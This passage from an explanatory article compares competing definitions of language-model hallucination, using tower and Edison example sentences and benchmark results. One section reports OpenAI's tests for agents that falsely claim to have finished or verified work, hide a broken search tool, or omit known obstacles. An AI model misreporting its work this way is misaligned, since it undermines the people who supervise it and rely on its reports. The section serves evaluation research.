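Huang and colleagues regard *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, another survey from 2023, as the work closest to their own. In it, Zhang and colleagues classify hallucinations more simply, by what they conflict with. An *input-conflicting* hallucination departs from what the user provided, a *context-conflicting* one from what the model wrote earlier, and a *fact-conflicting* one from established world knowledge.

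Most of Huang and colleagues' examples fit easily into Zhang and colleagues' categories. The Nile and untranslated-question examples are input-conflicting, the algebra example is context-conflicting, and the telephone example is fact-conflicting. The word "context" can be confusing, however, because Huang and colleagues use it for the material the user supplied, while Zhang and colleagues use it for the model's own earlier text.

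This scheme is easy to apply because each label names the reference to check against. Its weakness is the word "conflict", since Sentence B conflicts with nothing and so has no obvious place here either. The Parisian tiger fits only if the absence of any record counts as a conflict with the facts.

### When the model acts

None of these references is quite enough to check an agent, a model that uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor to carry out a task. Suppose a user asks an agent to correct the tower's height in the note, and the agent replies that it has done so, but the file still gives 500 metres. The checker has to open the file to find out whether the reply is true, because an encyclopedia doesn't record what the file contains.

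The reference here is the agent's environment: its files, the pages it visits, its tool results and the record of what it did. Unlike an article, this reference changes during the task, often because of the agent's own actions. An agent can also hallucinate in its actions without writing anything false, for example by trying to click a button that isn't on the page.

OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra for such false reports. One test uses coding tasks and counts misleading final reports, including false claims to have completed an action, verified a result or left work running in the background. Another gives the model a task that needs a web search, but with a broken search tool, and counts how often the model answers without disclosing the problem. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its coding work about four times as often as Astra and failed the search test about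 ten times as often. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty, so misreporting should be less common in normal use.

OpenAI classifies these tests under deception, not hallucination, because a model that misrepresents its work is harder for people to supervise. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) already had separate sections for the two. But a model could falsely report that "all the tests passed" because it misread the results or because it ignored them. Comparing the report with the record is enough to show that it is false, but calling it deceptive requires some evidence about how the model came to write it.

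Omissions are harder to classify with a scheme that sorts statements, because every statement in a report may be true even when the report leaves something out. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that its November models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

### Labels for the six sentences

The next table applies both schemes to the tower sentences and to F. OpenAI's labels depend on the task, so the table shows them for summarizing the note and for answering a question about the tower without it. Huang and colleagues' labels are for the case where the note is supplied. Sentence F answers a separate question, asked without a source.

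| Sentence | OpenAI, with the note | OpenAI, without it | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Work began in 1889. | Closed-domain | Open-domain | Context inconsistency and factual contradiction |
| (B) The tower is in Paris. | Closed-domain | Not a hallucination | Context inconsistency, if additions count |
| (C) Victor Hugo designed it. | Closed-domain | Open-domain | Factual contradiction; also context inconsistency, if additions count |
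| (D) It is 500 metres tall. | Not a hallucination | Open-domain | Factual contradiction |
| (E) It is 330 metres tall. | Closed-domain | Not a hallucination | Context inconsistency |
| (F) Edison invented the light bulb. | Does not apply | Open-domain | Factual contradiction (relation error) |

OpenAI's footnote mentions only "extra information", so A is closed-domain on the assumption that a wrong starting date counts as extra.

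For D and E, removing the note reverses OpenAI's verdict. Huang and colleagues' scheme applies both standards, and a plain statement of the height can't meet them, because 500 metres is false and 330 metres contradicts the note. The model could still write "According to the note, the tower is 500 metres tall", which is faithful and true.

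## Disputes over training data, confidence and a single definition

Sentence F, "Edison invented the light bulb", repeats a common myth, so a model that writes it has probably learned its training text well. Huang and colleagues class the sentence as a hallucination because it is false. Under the definition in *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), it would not be a hallucination if the training data contained the claim. Several people, including Ziwei Ji and Pascale Fung, co-wrote both *HalluLens* and the earlier survey by Ji and colleagues.

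### Falsehoods learned from training data

Bang and colleagues define hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the input or with the training data. They treat output that is wrong only about the world as a separate problem, which they call a failure of factuality. They keep the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but redefine them. Intrinsic hallucination is output that contradicts the input or lacks support in it. Extrinsic hallucination is output that is inconsistent with the training data on a point that the input neither supports nor refutes.

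Their main example is about the Olympics and dates from December 2024, after the Paris Games. A user asks when the latest Summer Olympics took place, and a model whose training data end in September 2023 answers that they were in Tokyo in 2021. This is out of date, but it matches the training data, so it is not a hallucination. If the model answers "Cape Town", which has never hosted the Games, that is an extrinsic hallucination. If the user supplies a document that puts the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is an intrinsic hallucination, even though it is true.

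The main reason for drawing the line here is that the two problems need different remedies. A model can avoid making things up by declining to answer when it lacks the information, but an outdated model needs new information, for instance from a search tool. Bang and colleagues would class TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions that OpenAI used for GPT-4, as a test of factuality only, because many of the errors it catches are ones that models learned from people.

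The drawback of Bang and colleagues' rule is that a statement does not count as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, give the example of training data that include both accurate news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy websites that claim he was born in Kenya. Under Bang and colleagues' rule, a model that says Obama was born in Kenya has not hallucinated.

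Ravichander and colleagues check output against established knowledge or the supplied context, and use the training data only to explain the errors they find. An error is Type A if the training data contained the correct fact, Type B if it contained a false one or a true one that the model took out of context, and Type C if it contained neither. An error can be both Type A and Type B, as "Kenya" would be.

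One of their tests looked at software packages, the ready-made code that a program can import. They searched large collections of training text for package names that eight models had made up, and found between 38 and 72 per cent of the names, depending on the model. Some belonged to files in a programmer's own project, and others to discontinued packages or to code in another programming language. It is hard to say whether such text "supports" the model's use of the name, but the user's program fails either way. The made-up name can also be a security risk, because an attacker can publish malicious code under it. Training data seem more useful for explaining an error than for deciding whether an output is an error.

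### Wikipedia and invented names as substitutes

Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data. Of the eight models in the package test, only OLMo came with published training data, so Ravichander and colleagues searched public collections of web text for the others. They acknowledge that this makes their results less accurate.

Bang and colleagues use substitutes instead. They assume that advanced models have trained on Wikipedia, and they invent names for things that no model can have read about. They then gave 13 models from 2024 three tasks:

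- **PreciseWikiQA** has 5,000 short questions based on Wikipedia pages, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. A language model writes new questions for each round of testing, so developers can't train on them in advance.
- **LongWiki** has 250 questions that need at least a paragraph, such as one on the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on the island of Réunion. A language model splits each answer into claims and checks them against Wikipedia. Bang and colleagues avoid web search here because it would test the claims against the latest facts.
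- **NonExistentRefusal** asks about things that do not exist, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica" or a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. A model fails if it treats them as real.

The table gives the results for four of the models, in per cent.

| Model | Short questions declined | Wrong when it answered | Correct, of all questions | Long answers: claims supported | Invented things accepted as real |
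|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4 | 45 | 53 | 71 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57 | 27 | 32 | 57 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 48 | 9 | 45 | 13 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 81 | 17 | 39 | 86 |

GPT-4o gave wrong answers to about 43 per cent of all the short questions, and Llama 3.1 405B to about 12 per cent. But GPT-4o also gave many more correct answers, because Llama declined more than half of the questions. Bang and colleagues report refusals alongside hallucination rates because a model that declined every question would never hallucinate but would be useless.

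These tasks are a good test of whether a model makes things up, but none is designed to test outdated facts or learned falsehoods, the cases on which Bang and colleagues' definition differs from Huang and colleagues'. The correct answers to the short questions are in Wikipedia and are almost always true, while Storyhouse does not exist and is not in the training data, so the two definitions would rarely disagree on these tasks. If a model gave a wrong answer that it had learned from another website, PreciseWikiQA would still count it as a hallucination, contrary to Bang and colleagues' own rule. Bang and colleagues also found that PreciseWikiQA ranks models in much the same order as SimpleQA, a test of factuality.

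The next table labels the example sentences under their definitions, on the assumption that the training data contain the correct facts about the tower and the myth about Edison, but nothing that supports A, C or D.

| Sentence | With the note | Without the note |
|---|---|---|
| (A) Work began in 1889. | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
| (B) The tower is in Paris. | Intrinsic | Not a hallucination |
| (C) Victor Hugo designed it. | Intrinsic and extrinsic | Extrinsic |
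| (D) It is 500 metres tall. | Not a hallucination | Extrinsic |
| (E) It is 330 metres tall. | Intrinsic | Not a hallucination |
| (F) Edison invented the light bulb. | Does not apply | Not a hallucination |

Sentence B is extrinsic under Ji and colleagues' definitions but intrinsic under those of Bang and colleagues, who moved unsupported additions into the intrinsic category. Sentence C is both intrinsic and extrinsic under Bang and colleagues' definitions, because neither the note nor the training data supports it.

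### Whether a hallucination must be confident

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that only confident errors should count as hallucinations. They consider these errors more dangerous because nothing in them prompts the reader to check. They classify refusals to answer, and answers with an explicit warning that they may be wrong, as *expressed uncertainty*. For example, if a model wrongly guesses, "It may have been Victor Hugo, but I'm not sure," the reader has a reason to check. OpenAI's definition of open-domain hallucination also requires confidence.

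Kim and colleagues examined 91 text-focused papers with "hallucination" in the title, published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 32 defined hallucination as a confident error, 36 as any factual error, 19 as unfaithfulness to a source and 4 as inconsistency within an answer. Kim and colleagues placed *HalluLens* in the "any factual error" group, although Bang and colleagues explicitly exclude factual errors that match the training data.

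Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. Of these, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 had done so in their own work. The survey was small, and its participants were volunteers. "Uncertainty" in this question also included statistical estimates of a model's uncertainty, so the 23 may not all accept Kim and colleagues' definition.

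Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, take the opposite view and count every factually wrong output as a hallucination. They then sort the errors by whether the model has the correct knowledge and how certain it is:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Has the knowledge** | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| **Lacks the knowledge** | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

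With this approach, a developer can't lower a model's hallucination rate just by training it to add "I'm not sure" to its wrong answers. Kim and colleagues' definition would allow that, which is one reason to report expressed uncertainty as a separate figure, as they advise.

The two groups also mean different things by confidence. Simhi and colleagues measure certainty with a score, such as the probability the model gives to the words of its answer. Kim and colleagues look only at the text of the answer. A model can write "Victor Hugo designed it" without any caveat while giving that answer a low probability, so the answer can be confident by Kim and colleagues' definition but uncertain by Simhi and colleagues' measure.

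Even the confidence a response expresses can be hard to judge. In one of Bang and colleagues' tests, a Claude 3 model described an invented plant as a flowering species native to Mexico and added that this was all it could "confidently provide". This sounds cautious, but the caution applies only to what the model left out, not to the false description.

### Asking the same question in other words

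Kim and colleagues divide hallucinations into two types by asking the same question in different ways. The name of one type, *semantic illusion*, comes from the trick question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Many people answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. The other type is *confabulation*, a clinical term for false stories that fill gaps in a person's memory.

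The test works as follows:

1. The model answers a question, and the answer is not correct.
2. The researchers rephrase the question without adding hints. They also vary the instructions and the settings that control how the model picks its words.
3. If any of these attempts produces the correct answer, the error is a semantic illusion.
4. If none does, but the model expresses uncertainty at least once, the label is expressed uncertainty.
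5. If every answer is wrong and confident, the error is a confabulation.

If a model says that Victor Hugo designed the Eiffel Tower but answers correctly when asked "Whose design was the Eiffel Tower?", its first answer is a semantic illusion. Better prompting may be enough to fix it, because the model can produce the right answer. Fixing a confabulation probably requires outside information or more training.

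The labels depend on which variations the researchers try. Kim and colleagues tested two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on factual questions. With instructions to give only an answer, 36 per cent of the errors were confabulations and 2 per cent were expressed uncertainty. With an added instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4 per cent and expressed uncertainty rose to 32 per cent, while semantic illusions hardly changed.

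More attempts can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion, but never the reverse. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the confabulation rate as an upper limit on how often the knowledge is out of reach. They found that the labels become fairly stable after about ten rephrasings. But their full test used 30 rephrasings, three or four instructions and five settings, or at least 450 attempts per question. A single correct answer is enough to change the label, and although they checked that the rephrasings did not give the answer away, it could still be a lucky guess.

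The test also fits poorly with their own definition of hallucinations as confident errors. It labels questions rather than individual answers, so its labels can be the opposite of what the definition implies. If a model first says "I don't know" and then answers a rephrased question correctly, the test labels this semantic illusion, which counts as a hallucination. If the model first gives a confident wrong answer and later admits uncertainty, without ever being right, the test labels this expressed uncertainty, which does not count as one.

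Still, the distinction greatly affects results that researchers usually report as a single figure. Kim and colleagues tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The seven detectors based on uncertainty gave their highest average hallucination scores to expressed uncertainty, which Kim and colleagues don't count as hallucination. When the model was allowed to say "I don't know", these detectors missed on average half of the remaining confabulations, compared with 36 per cent of semantic illusions, but the results differed widely between methods.

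The gap was wider for correction. Without that permission, uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30 per cent of the semantic illusions they detected and 4 per cent of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20 per cent of the confabulations. Some gap is expected, since an answer that a model never gets right in hundreds of attempts will be hard to correct. But the methods saw only the original wording, and several do not work by rephrasing. Simhi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they adjusted models' internal activity to make answers more accurate. This removed up to 22 per cent of hallucinations where the model had the knowledge, and less than 8 per cent where it lacked it.

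Other evidence also suggests that uncertainty is a poor stand-in for hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* compares 46 uncertainty measures and finds that their link to hallucination is often weak and varies with the task. In one test, Llama 2 13B had to base its answers on supplied documents. The best uncertainty measure scored 0.69 at picking out the answers with hallucinations, while answer length alone scored 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

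### One definition with adjustable parts

Liu and colleagues argue that the rival definitions share a structure and differ only in a few choices. Their unified definition asks anyone who checks for hallucinations to state these choices:

- The *reference world* is whatever settles what is true for the task, such as a document, a database or the current state of a web page.
- The *view* is the part of that world that the model can see.
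- The *conflict policy* decides which source wins when two disagree.
- The *truth function* labels each claim true, false or unknown in light of these choices.

Let x be the input, y the output, C(y) the set of claims in y, and T the truth function. Then y contains a hallucination if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y).

In the Sherlock Holmes example, the model can see the passage about Baker Street whichever reference world is chosen. The answer that Holmes has no real address is false, and therefore a hallucination, if the passage is the reference world. It is true if the reference is the real world and the policy puts real-world facts above the passage.

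This helps most when the reference world is completely known. In chess, a program can generate any number of positions and check a model's claims about them. The claim "White can capture Black's queen in one move" is false if a pawn is in the way, and no human has to label it. Researchers can also change the model's view by showing it the whole board or only the list of moves. The scheme also helps explain why search tools reduce some hallucinations and not others. They widen the model's view of facts in documents, but they do little when the truth depends on the state of a running program.

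The difficulty with Liu and colleagues' definition is that only false claims count as hallucinations. In one of their examples, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, and the model has a document that describes Freedonia as a fictional country with no real capital. The model names a capital and adds that the country has two million people. Liu and colleagues label the capital false but the population unknown. If the model had made up only the population, it would not have hallucinated under their definition, although most people would call that a hallucination.

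The same problem affects summaries. Maynez and colleagues count unsupported additions as hallucinations, but the source usually isn't enough to tell whether an addition is true. Liu and colleagues' summarization example avoids this with a rule that the article is a "complete and authoritative description of the events", so anything it leaves out is false. Their definition then covers Maynez and colleagues' additions, but only by treating "The tower is in Paris" as a false statement. It would be more natural to read each sentence of a summary as a claim about what the source contains, so that "The tower is in Paris" means "The note places the tower in Paris", which is false.

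The definition is also unclear about confidence. A hedged claim such as "X is likely true" falls outside it unless the model gives something testable, such as a probability. Liu and colleagues say they mean to cover only errors in a model's picture of the world, not cases where the model is uncertain but has learned to sound sure. Yet their formula depends only on the output, so a false claim counts as a hallucination whether or not the model was uncertain. They also argue that teaching models to admit uncertainty is not a full solution, since an agent that admits it can't find the "Submit" button on a web page still hasn't submitted the form.

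The table applies their definition to the tower sentences with three different sets of choices.

| Sentence | Note is the reference and complete | Note is the reference but incomplete | World is the reference and overrides the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Work began in 1889. | Hallucination | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| (B) The tower is in Paris. | Hallucination | Unknown | True |
| (C) Victor Hugo designed it. | Hallucination | Unknown | Hallucination |
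| (D) It is 500 metres tall. | True | True | Hallucination |
| (E) It is 330 metres tall. | Hallucination | Hallucination | True |

If the note is treated as complete, the unified definition counts the same hallucinations as Maynez and colleagues. If the note is treated as incomplete, the definition counts the sentences that Ji and colleagues call intrinsic hallucinations. If the world is the reference, it counts Huang and colleagues' factuality hallucinations. The definition can therefore reproduce much of the earlier work, but someone still has to choose the settings. Liu and colleagues accept that conflict policies can be subjective and that open-ended questions have no complete reference world. For such questions, they suggest a fixed substitute, such as a dated copy of Wikipedia. Two researchers who disagree about sentence E could use the scheme to find which choice divides them, but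 they would need some other reason to prefer one.
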